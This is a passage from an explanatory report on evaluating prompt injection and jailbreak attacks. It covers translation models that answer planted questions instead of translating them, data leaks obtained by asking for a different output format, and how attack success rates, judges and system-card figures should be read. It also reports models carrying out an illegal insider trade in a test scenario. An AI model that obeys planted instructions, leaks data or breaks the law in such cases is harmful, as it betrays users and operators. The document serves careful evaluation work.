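But lack of translation skill is a poor explanation for the clearest failures. Claude 3 was among the best translators in the 2024 suite, and it answered nearly every question under the direct instruction. CycleL, which could barely translate, gave no answers under the same instruction when translating into German. Google Translate also usually translated the question correctly before answering it.

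**Confusion about the task** has better support. Given a question to translate, Sun and Miceli-Barone's older models often failed to return a question, even when they had not been told to answer it. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, reports a similar problem with small open models, which often gave background about a sentence's subject instead of translating it. The researchers had to make the request more explicit and word it differently for different models.

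The Google case fits this explanation in one respect. The English note was already in the target language, so it needed no translation and read like a message to the translator. That would explain why notes in other languages were translated. An easy test would be to translate an English text containing a French note into French, but the LessWrong post doesn't mention trying this.

In the 2024 results, though, Claude 3 and Llama 3 returned nearly all clean questions as questions, so general confusion doesn't fully explain the failures that occurred when an instruction was planted in the text. Developers also train these models to do what users ask, and a line telling the model to stop translating could well come from a real user who has changed their mind.

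Whether this is a security flaw depends partly on who writes the text and who reads the output. When someone types a question into Google Translate and gets an answer, only they see the result. The drug and malware screenshots would matter more, because there the user is trying to get content that Google doesn't want its model to produce. The most worrying case is when one person writes the text and someone else has to translate it. The LessWrong author suggests that an instruction planted in a web page could cause it to be mistranslated for every visitor, but did not test web pages or documents.

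The lamp shop's staff are in this position, but the 2024 suite doesn't measure the risk to them, which is that a sender could make the model leave out a complaint or change a number. It shows only that a sender can make a model answer a question instead of translating it, which readers would probably notice.

The shop could tell the explanations apart by adding one sentence at a time to the same set of letters and sending each version several times. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

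| Sentence added to the letter | Poor skill | Confusion about the task | Obedience to planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about the weather | Worse translation | No effect | No effect |
| The customer's own question about the guarantee | Worse translation | The assistant answers it | No effect |
| A request that the shop phone before delivery | Worse translation | The assistant replies to it | No effect |
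| A request to the translator to answer the crow question | Worse translation | The assistant answers it | The assistant answers it |
| A request to the translator to leave out the complaint | Worse translation | Hard to predict | The complaint disappears |

The published tests mostly cover the crow question and plain questions. They leave out the requests that customers would naturally make, which a translator meets every day. If the assistant mishandles those, the shop has a problem with honest customers as well as hostile ones. The last row would show whether a stranger can change what the staff believe about a letter. Someone who reads both languages would have to check it, because none of the automatic measures in the 2024 suite was designed to find a missing sentence.

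### Remedies and later tests

The easiest remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt. Sun and Miceli-Barone found that with a single example, Llama 2's performance no longer declined as model size increased. But four examples didn't stop Claude 3 from answering, instead of translating, almost every directly attacked question in the 2024 suite. Examples of ordinary translations may show a model that it should translate, but not what to do when the text contains a request for something else.

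Tuning a model for translation looks more promising. Under the direct instruction, the tuned models did better than the general-purpose ones according to both the judge and the question mark test. The suite doesn't compare the same model before and after tuning, though, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Tuned models can also fail. When translating into Russian, one of them, IOL_Research, answered more than half of the directly attacked questions, according to the judge. Another option is an older system that can only translate. Users who switched Google Translate to Classic mode in effect chose this option, and gave up whatever improvement in idiom and style the new mode offered.

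A developer can also warn the model about this problem in the system prompt. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of how to identify models from their outputs, used the same version of GPT-4o mini that had judged the WMT suite, with the temperature set to zero, to translate English prompts into Persian and Chinese. Many of the prompts requested things such as code or diagrams, so the model could easily have carried them out instead of translating them. The researchers instructed it to return only the translated prompt and to translate such requests without executing them. This wording is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't create a firm boundary between instructions and data.

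Filters that reject any text containing a planted instruction are a poor fit for translation, because they would block letters that the assistant could have translated perfectly well. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, propose a filter that tries to predict whether the model will actually obey. It works while the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything. At that stage, many small components of the model, called attention heads, each spread a fixed amount of weight over the tokens in the prompt. For each head, the filter calculates

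$$\rho=\frac{S_{\mathrm{ins}}}{S_{\mathrm{ins}}+S_{\mathrm{data}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{ins}}$ is the weight on the developer's instructions, $S_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the weight on the text to be processed, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a head puts 0.3 of its weight on the lamp shop's instructions and 0.1 on the customer's letter, with the rest on role markers, the ratio is about 0.75. If 0.1 then moves from the instructions to the letter, the ratio falls to about 0.5.

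Two simple classifiers then use the ratios from all the heads, one to estimate whether the text contains a planted instruction and the other to estimate whether the model will follow it. The filter rejects the text only if both estimates are positive. Suppose 100 letters contain planted instructions and the model would obey ten of them. An ordinary detector that caught all 100 would needlessly reject 90 letters, while a perfect version of this filter would reject only the ten.

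Qin and colleagues report near-perfect detection and substantially fewer needless rejections across four tasks and six open models. Their tests included attackers who could see the classifiers' scores. The method requires access to the model's attention weights, so a shop that rents a model over the internet couldn't use it. The developer also needs labelled examples of successful and failed attacks on that particular model. Someone must still handle the rejected letters, perhaps by sending them to an older translation system.

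The 2024 suite doesn't seem to have run again at WMT in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes a move towards harder source texts, whole multi-paragraph documents, and professional human annotators. Those changes would also help an injection test. The competition's format had limited Miceli-Barone and Sun to single lines of text, so their suite could not have found the Google Translate fault, which needed a line break.

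Since then, WMT (2026) has let people who supply a test suite specify the prompt. Researchers could now send the same attacked letters once with only an instruction to translate and once with an added sentence saying to translate any requests in the text, and measure how much that sentence helps on current models.

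## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is a fraction, so its value depends on what the tester counts. The lamp shop had 60 failures in 1,000 responses, all from 16 of the 20 delivery-note wordings, and these counts give at least four rates.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 60 of 1,000 = 6% | How often a message picked at random from the tester's list gets the code |
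| Wordings that failed at least once | 16 of 200 = 8% | How many of the wordings get the code if someone sends each one five times |
| Responses in the worst family | 60 of 100 = 60% | How often a delivery note with a planted instruction works |
| Families with any failure | 1 of 10 = 10% | How many of the tester's ideas worked at all |

If the tester sent every wording another 45 times, the rate for responses would probably stay near 6%, but the rate for wordings could only stay the same or rise. A wording that works one time in 30 has about a 16% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and an 82% chance in 50. The share of wordings that succeed at least once therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of tries per wording.

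The 60% for delivery notes has a margin of error, since another 100 responses would have given a slightly different count. For $n$ independent responses with failure rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here the interval is roughly 50% to 70%.

But responses to the same wording aren't independent. If every response had the same 60% chance of failing, a wording would have no failures in five tries only about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$), but four of the 20 wordings had none. Some notes evidently work much better than others, so we learn less about delivery notes in general by repeating a note than by trying a new one. In the extreme case, where each wording either always works or never does, the 100 responses provide only 20 independent pieces of evidence.

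A simple remedy is to calculate a failure rate for each wording and treat those 20 rates as the data. The margin of error then grows from about ±10 points to between ±14 and ±20, depending on how often each of the 16 wordings failed. This method still treats the 20 wordings as a random sample of the notes a stranger might write, although one tester wrote them all.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

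$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=1\%$ and $k=100$, this comes to about 63%. The attacker averages one success per 100 tries, but some runs of 100 contain two or three, and more than a third contain none.

The system cards in which developers describe their tests of new models now include figures that let readers check this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that Anthropic model from Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat took figures from a February 2026 card for the next version, which was tested operating a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a later card on two newer models. The table's last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

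| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is largest after many attempts. This is probably because some targets are much harder than others, as with the delivery notes. Suppose attacks always fail against nine out of ten targets and succeed half the time against the tenth. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of success in 100 tries, but the attacker will succeed against only one target in ten however long the attack lasts. Whenever targets differ in difficulty, applying the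 formula to their average rate overestimates the chance of success over repeated attempts.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who reads the replies and improves the next attempt will do better than the formula suggests. Varying the wording helps even if the attacker learns nothing from the replies. Based on the tester's results, a stranger who picks one of the 20 delivery notes at random and sends it five times has about an 80% chance of getting the code, while one who picks again at random each time has about a 99% chance. The company can also react to earlier attempts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained that model so that it can refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. A flagged attacker's later attempts would then be less likely to work than the first.

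The same calculation limits what a run with no failures can prove. A system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 independent tries only about 5% of the time, so a clean run would be surprising if the rate were much higher. But a system with a 0.5% failure rate would pass all 300 about 22% of the time. Dividing three by the number of tries gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run. If the 300 tries consist of 60 wordings sent five times each, and the repeats add almost no information, that limit is three in 60, or 5%.

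The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded across 129 test scenarios. By the same shortcut, that result is compatible with successful attacks in about 2.3% of similar scenarios. This is still a very good result, but an agent that visits thousands of web pages could encounter a few successful attacks.

### Prompt injection in system cards

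OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reports prompt injection in two ways. The internal tests use attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to attack its other models, and give the average share of attacks that the tested model withstood. For instructions hidden in outside content, this share rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The external test uses 1,810 attacks from contests run by Gray Swan and gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over kinds of harmful action. That chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

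Both 0.21% and 8.5% are therefore accurate success rates for prompt injection on Astra. The number of attempts explains only part of the gap, since 15 independent tries at 0.21% would succeed at least once only about 3% of the time. The attacks also differ. OpenAI trained Astra using automated attacks in the GPT-Red approach, so some of the improvement on the internal test may be specific to attacks of that kind.

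The two methods can even produce conflicting rankings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates from OpenAI's internal tests of three GPT-5.6 models. The rates were 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, which makes Sol the weakest of the three. But the card that Schneier on Security quotes describes the other GPT-5.6 models as less robust than Sol, based on a Gray Swan benchmark and 15 attempts. Each ranking could be right for the set of attacks it used.

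Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also reports the chance of success within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, but its results may not be directly comparable with OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate was 2.0%, less than a quarter of Astra's. However, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which both companies tested, was 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The companies may have used different selections of attacks, settings or safeguards, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

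Both cards include Sol, so the other two models can be compared through it. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in one card, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in the other. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but it assumes that the differences between the tests change every model's rate by the same proportion. Testing both models on the same attacks with the same settings would give much better evidence.

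The success rate also depends on the type of application. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, although attacks on the same model often succeeded in the graphical interface. In a later article, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt success rate of 7.03% against the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards switched on. The higher rate in the later coding test does not show that Anthropic's models had become weaker, because that test used an adaptive attacker, and a harder test would also raise the success rate.

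### Errors by the judge

The lamp shop's tester could search for a dummy code, which made false alarms almost impossible. If a model had judged the responses instead, and had caught all 60 real failures but wrongly flagged 3% of the 940 sound responses, it would have raised about 28 false alarms. Nearly a third of its 88 flags would have been wrong, and the tester would have reported a failure rate of 8.8% instead of 6%.

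Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule. If $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, $t$ is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of sound responses that it wrongly flags, then the average measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In the example, this is $1\times0.06+0.03\times0.94=0.088$. The tester can also calculate $\alpha$ from a measured rate $r$, using $\alpha=(r-f)/(t-f)$, but this requires good estimates of $t$ and $f$. If the tester reads 100 sound responses by hand and the judge wrongly flagged three of them, the judge's long-run false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which is about 6 to 80 false alarms among 940 sound responses.

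False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. In the delivery-note family, only 40 responses were sound, so the same judge would raise about one false alarm alongside 60 real failures. For a system with a true failure rate of 0.2%, like Opus 5's on a single attempt, the measured rate would be 3.2%, and about 15 of every 16 flags would be wrong. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a test allows 15 attempts and counts any flag as a success for the attacker, a judge that independently flags 3% of sound responses would report a success about 37% of the time, even against a system that never failed.

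Two systems with the same true rate can get different scores from the same judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first system's failures and 16% of its sound responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Its overall accuracy is the same for both because it misses more failures in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second.

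Chouldechova and her co-authors cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Another study found that jailbreaks could lead a model to make up material that commonly used judges counted as a success, so a jailbreak that confuses the model could score well without obtaining anything harmful. Chouldechova and her co-authors recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system and, where necessary, for each method of attack.

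### Partial failures

Even a perfectly accurate judge needs a rule for scoring partly harmful responses. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) scored 3,312 tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in two ways. The attack success rate was 22.6% under a pass-or-fail rule and 52.7% under a four-level scale that gave partial credit to attacks that obtained some of the harmful information.

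Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe this as a vulnerability 2.3 times as high, but the models' responses were the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the scoring. The weighted figure isn't a share of anything, so it doesn't mean that 52.7% of the attacks succeeded. A reader could easily make that mistake when comparing it with another study's pass-or-fail rate.

Their reason for using weights is good. Under a pass-or-fail rule, a model that appears to refuse but reveals 30% of the harmful information gets the same score as one that reveals nothing. But choosing the weights is difficult. Suppose that in 200 of the lamp shop's 940 sound responses, the assistant had withheld the discount code but revealed its first few characters. The rate would rise from 6% to 16% if each of these counted as half a failure, but only to 11% if each counted as a quarter.

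For the shop, the pass-or-fail rule is probably better, because part of a code won't get anyone a discount. With harmful instructions, half an answer may still be useful to someone, so a weighted score makes more sense. In either case, if a report gives the number of responses at each level, readers can apply their own weights.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means the quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means each test measures its quantity accurately. Meeting both is enough for a meaningful comparison, and a large sample can't make up for missing either.

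Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, in which the newer method scored 89% and the older one 31%. For the newer method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each harmful request, eight from each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the method counted as successful if the judge found that response harmful. The older method got only one response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the newer method would have had a large advantage even if it were no better.

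To see how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and her co-authors repeated the experiment with 49 responses from each combination. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance adds up over 49 tries.

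Chouldechova and her co-authors also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the original request. A large study had compared 17 methods, using about 50 attempts for each, with a baseline that sent each unaltered request once. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. When Chouldechova and her co-authors sent the unaltered requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%. A study that allows a method many attempts should therefore allow its baseline the same number.

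The same 160 requests illustrate poor validity. Some categories had baseline success rates of 80% to 94%, but they included harmless requests, such as how the subscription model of adult websites works and tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and her co-authors found only one where an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests mostly shows that the models answer ordinary questions.

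The choice of attacks can also favour one model. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI assembled prompts that its attacking models had produced to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models do badly on these prompts, as OpenAI acknowledges in the card, so the gap between old and new models overstates the improvement. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data, but those prompts also targeted earlier models. PromptRobust had the same problem when it tested GPT-4 only on prompts made for ChatGPT.

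Readers often can't repair a bad comparison afterwards, because published studies rarely keep every response. The lamp shop's log does, so another tester could, for example, count only the first try of each wording.

### Refusals in other languages

Comparisons between languages combine several of these problems. Researchers often translate a set of harmful requests and measure how many the model refuses. A low refusal rate doesn't always mean a high attack success rate, because a model may neither refuse a request nor give a useful answer.

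*A Framework to Assess Multilingual Vulnerabilities of LLMs* (Tang, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in eight languages. A model judge gave separate scores, from 0 to 1, for rejection, relevance (whether the response fitted the request) and legality. All the models are now out of date, but the contrast between English and Sinhala, a language with little training data, is still instructive.

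| Model | Rejection, English | Rejection, Sinhala | Relevance, English | Relevance, Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Judged only by how often it refused, GPT-3.5 went from very safe in English to very unsafe in Sinhala. But its relevance score fell almost to zero, so few of its answers were probably useful. In one of the study's examples, translated from Chinese, a user asks how to bug someone's phone and the model suggests polite ways to call them. Tang and colleagues conclude that low refusal rates in languages like Sinhala often pose little actual risk.

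Their evidence supports this well for Sinhala but less well for some other languages. In Bengali, GPT-4 scored 0.69 for rejection and 0.49 for relevance. The relevance score covers refusals as well as answers, so the averages don't show what share of responses were both relevant and harmful, which is what an attack success rate should measure. The risk also depends on the models remaining bad at the language, and developers are trying to improve them.

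The judge was unreliable in Sinhala too. Native speakers scored a sample of 71 prompts per language. For GPT-4, their rejection scores correlated with the judge's at 0.93 in Chinese but 0.55 in Sinhala. For Llama 3, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.21. Llama 3 often repeated the question or wrote nonsense in Sinhala, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the judge counted some of this as refusal. This probably explains why Llama 3 seemed to refuse twice as often in Sinhala as in English. The translated prompts were also worse in Sinhala, with an average quality of 3.4 out of 5 compared with 4.7 in Chinese, so a model may sometimes have received a garbled request.

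*AfriGuard* (2026), a study of ten African languages, shows the opposite error. With an existing refusal detector, it found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of the languages. Its own detector, applied to the models' outputs, found higher rates. The study suggests that this is partly because its detector can read longer texts without cutting them off. Both detectors found more refusals for English prompts, but the size of the difference depended on the detector.

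Newer models seem to do better. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) measured harmful responses instead of missing refusals, using single requests in English and four languages with little training data. Only a DeepSeek model exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. An earlier study using the same set of requests found a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. The studies tested different models and probably used different judges, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

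English had the lowest harmful response rate for every model, which suggests that language has a small effect on whether a response is harmful. The researchers conclude that language affects whether a response is nonsensical or irrelevant, but not whether it is harmful. The claim about harm is too strong, because the lack of a statistically significant effect for any single model may only mean that the samples were too small to detect one.

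Pass-or-fail scoring is also difficult when a response is only partly harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that models responding in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu or Kiswahili sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. A judge that looks for warnings would pass such a response, while one that looks for harmful content would fail it. When a human and the model judge disagreed on whether a response was a refusal, the study used the human's verdict.

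Some multilingual tests are useful mainly for showing that a failure is possible. In *Preliminary Results of LLM Vulnerability Testing in Less Common Languages*, Kumar, Mardi and colleagues (2026) ran one 20-step jailbreak script in five languages and concluded that no model was completely resistant. But because they used only one script and an experimental scoring system, the differences they found between languages may be due to the script.

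*A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs* (Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz, 2026) compares GPT-4o with four models from TowerLLM, a family specialised for translation. Each model received up to 170 requests in English and the same requests in Portuguese, and one person labelled each response as appropriate or not. Responses were also sorted into more detailed categories, including whether they engaged with harmful content. The table converts the paper's counts into failure rates.

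| Model | Not appropriate, English | Not appropriate, Portuguese | Engaged, English | Engaged, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 12% | 19% | 29% |
| Vesuvius 3.0 | 23% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| Sugarloaf 3.1 | 5% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Sugarloaf 4.0 | 10% | 21% | 21% | 31% |
| Vesuvius 4.0 | 6% | 12% | 15% | 22% |

GPT-4o was almost equally safe in both languages under the first label, but its failure rate was ten points higher in Portuguese under the second. Three models had the same 12% failure rate in Portuguese under the first label but differed by up to ten points under the second. Both labels were applied to the same responses, so the result depends on how strictly the annotator defined a failure.

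Pandeiro and colleagues also calculated a safety score, adding a point for each good category and subtracting one for each bad category. They report that the safest model in Portuguese was Sugarloaf 3.1 by safety percentage but Vesuvius 4.0 by safety score. Sugarloaf had a percentage of 87.95% and a score of 221, while Vesuvius had 87.88% and 222. With about 165 responses per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so neither measure shows which model is safer. The safety score also subtracted a point for each failed request, such as a reply that broke off or came out in the wrong language. Sugarloaf had 12 of these and Vesuvius had six. Without that deduction, Sugarloaf would have scored five points higher than Vesuvius.

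A second annotator checked about a tenth of the data. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the two annotators scored between 0.67 and 1 on whether a response was appropriate, depending on the model and language, but only between 0.36 and 0.74 on the detailed categories. The ten-point difference for GPT-4o uses one of these detailed categories, which the annotators found harder to agree on.

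## Whether a test result holds for the deployed product

The lamp shop's tester worked on a copy of the support assistant, with invented orders and a dummy code. Even if the tester counted every failure correctly, the result describes only that copy as it was that week. Customers use the live assistant, which may have different settings or run on a newer model, and some customers may be more inventive than the tester.

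### The model and the application

Many published tests send prompts straight to a model, without the rest of the product. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a company's support assistant that refused direct questions about itself but exposed internal data when testers asked for a different output format.

The model leaked internal data despite a safeguard in its system prompt, but the application had given it that data and passed its replies on to the user. A test of the model alone couldn't have found this leak, because the model would have had no company documents to reveal. Another model might leak less often, but the application is the better place for a fix because developers can directly control what the model receives and what happens to its replies.

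A filter on the output has to recognise the data in whatever form the model writes it. The lamp shop tester's own search at first missed two codes that the assistant had spelled out letter by letter. El Yadini of the security firm Quarkslab calls output filtering the only fix that holds, which therefore seems too strong. Keeping data out of the prompt protects it in every format, although a support assistant can't answer many questions without some documents.

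For confidentiality, El Yadini demonstrated the leak on a simplified copy of the assistant, and had to choose a model for it because the customer's model was unknown. The copy therefore shows how the leak works but not how often it would succeed against the real assistant. The lamp shop's 60 failures might not all occur in the live shop either. If the live checkout cuts delivery notes off at 100 characters and the copy didn't, some of the 16 successful wordings might not fit.

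### Settings and interfaces

Researchers usually test a model through its API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. Ordinary users reach the model through a website or an app, where the company may add its own system prompt, filters and tools.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chatbot website. The prompts came from nine benchmarks covering areas including general abilities, social bias and flattery. The researchers sent every prompt five times, and submitted the API and website versions within seconds of each other so that an update was unlikely to explain a difference. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and agreement between repeated answers was 2.1 points higher.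 For ChatGPT, the performance gap between the API and the website was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the temperature and reasoning settings. This didn't reliably close the gap, so a tester who copies every visible setting may still be testing something different from the product. Part of the gap could come from different model versions, because the companies don't reveal exactly which one the website uses. None of the benchmarks involved an attack. A website's filters might stop attacks that work through the API, while its tools might give an attacker more to exploit.

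A model can behave better or worse through the API than in the deployed product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which a second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. But if the direction of the gap varies between models, no standard correction can convert API results into website results.

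Settings within an API can also change a test's result. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition to plant instructions in material that AI agents read. Afterwards they replayed 2,449 successful attacks on an open model, Kimi K2. The attacks worked 30% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't. The true difference may be larger, because contestants had developed some of these attacks against the reasoning version.

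There is less evidence about whether results vary by region. Wang and colleagues sent all their requests from one network, so location could not distort their comparison, but its effect remains unknown. The failed attempts to repeat the Google Translate trick show how hard it is for outsiders to trace such differences. The lamp shop can do this more easily because it owns the product. Its tester could put the dummy code into the live assistant for an hour and repeat a few dozen probes from the countries where the shop's customers live.

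### Model updates

Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had reversed. Without a record from the provider, they couldn't say what had changed.

Small differences are harder to interpret. In a manual check for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its systems, but random variation in the model's output could also explain a single failure.

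Announced updates don't reliably make models safer. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases from four model families. Attack success rates rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. For GPT models, the rate rose by 18% for prompts that included images but fell by 4% for text-only prompts, so a text-only product would have become slightly safer even though the model became less safe overall.

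*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a larger reversal. An attacking model tried to get three Anthropic models to answer 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. All three models faced two kinds of attack, one in which the attacking model revised its prompts after seeing the replies and one in which it made a single persuasive attempt.

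| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success among replies, revised prompts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success among replies, single persuasive prompt | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest model and has the highest rate. Fable 5 did better partly because it returned nothing in almost half the attempts. Among the prompts that got a reply, the revised attacks worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but the models still differed greatly on the persuasive attacks.

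Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the higher success rates may reflect a weaker target or a stronger attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both rates by a similar factor, whereas success with persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63% of attempts and success with revised prompts only from 5.02% to 8.75%. This isn't convincing, because persuasion relies on a single attempt, whose success depends entirely on how well the attacker writes it, while an attacker who revises prompts can recover from a poor start. A better writer could therefore improve persuasion much more than revised prompts.

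The two tests also used different programs to decide when to stop revising an attack. The judges later rejected about 40% of the successes reported against Fable 5, but only 6% of those against Fable 5.1. An attack that stops at a false success may miss a real one, which would make Fable 5 look safer than it is. Franco acknowledges that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question and that nobody has done it. The results are a good reason to retest after every update, but they don't yet establish that this update made the model less safe.

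### Published test prompts

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include prompts that researchers published to test older models. The usual worry is that a model will learn to pass a test it has already seen. *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, 2026) suggests that the opposite can also happen.

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes a test based on a scenario, first released in November 2023, in which an assistant has the chance to take part in illegal insider trading and should refuse. The test used 200 rewordings with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Each model received every prompt 100 times, and the violation rate was the share of runs in which it carried out the illegal trade.

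Claude Sonnet 4 refused the trade every time. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, but in very few with the much longer versions and almost none with the much shorter ones. Llama 3.3 made it in over 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost none with the much shorter versions. The training data for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 is more recent than the prompt, and Henselmans and Libert think that exposure to the prompt may have created a narrow blind spot.

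The measurements are extensive, but the evidence for this cause is weak. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst on prompts close to the published one, although its training data should predate that prompt's publication. Aithos suggests that the original wording may be very good at producing the behaviour, which could also explain the newer models' results. Researchers are more likely to publish a scenario that produced a striking failure, and most rewordings of an unusually effective prompt will work less well.

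The pattern of failures isn't clear evidence of memorization either. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length as on the exact published text, so length or structure may matter more than familiarity. Llama 3.3 also had high violation rates on longer versions. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, found that superficial changes to an insider trading prompt could raise three models' violation rates from 0% to between 70% and 88%. A rate of 85% for one wording is therefore not unusual enough to need a special explanation.

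A stronger study would train two copies of a model, one with the published prompt in its data and one without, and compare them on the same rewordings. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, but they could with a small open one. Henselmans and Libert's advice to use many wordings and keep some private is sound whatever the cause. Depending on the wording, a tester with only one prompt could have reported that Llama 3.3 almost always broke the law or almost never did.

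### Attackers who adapt

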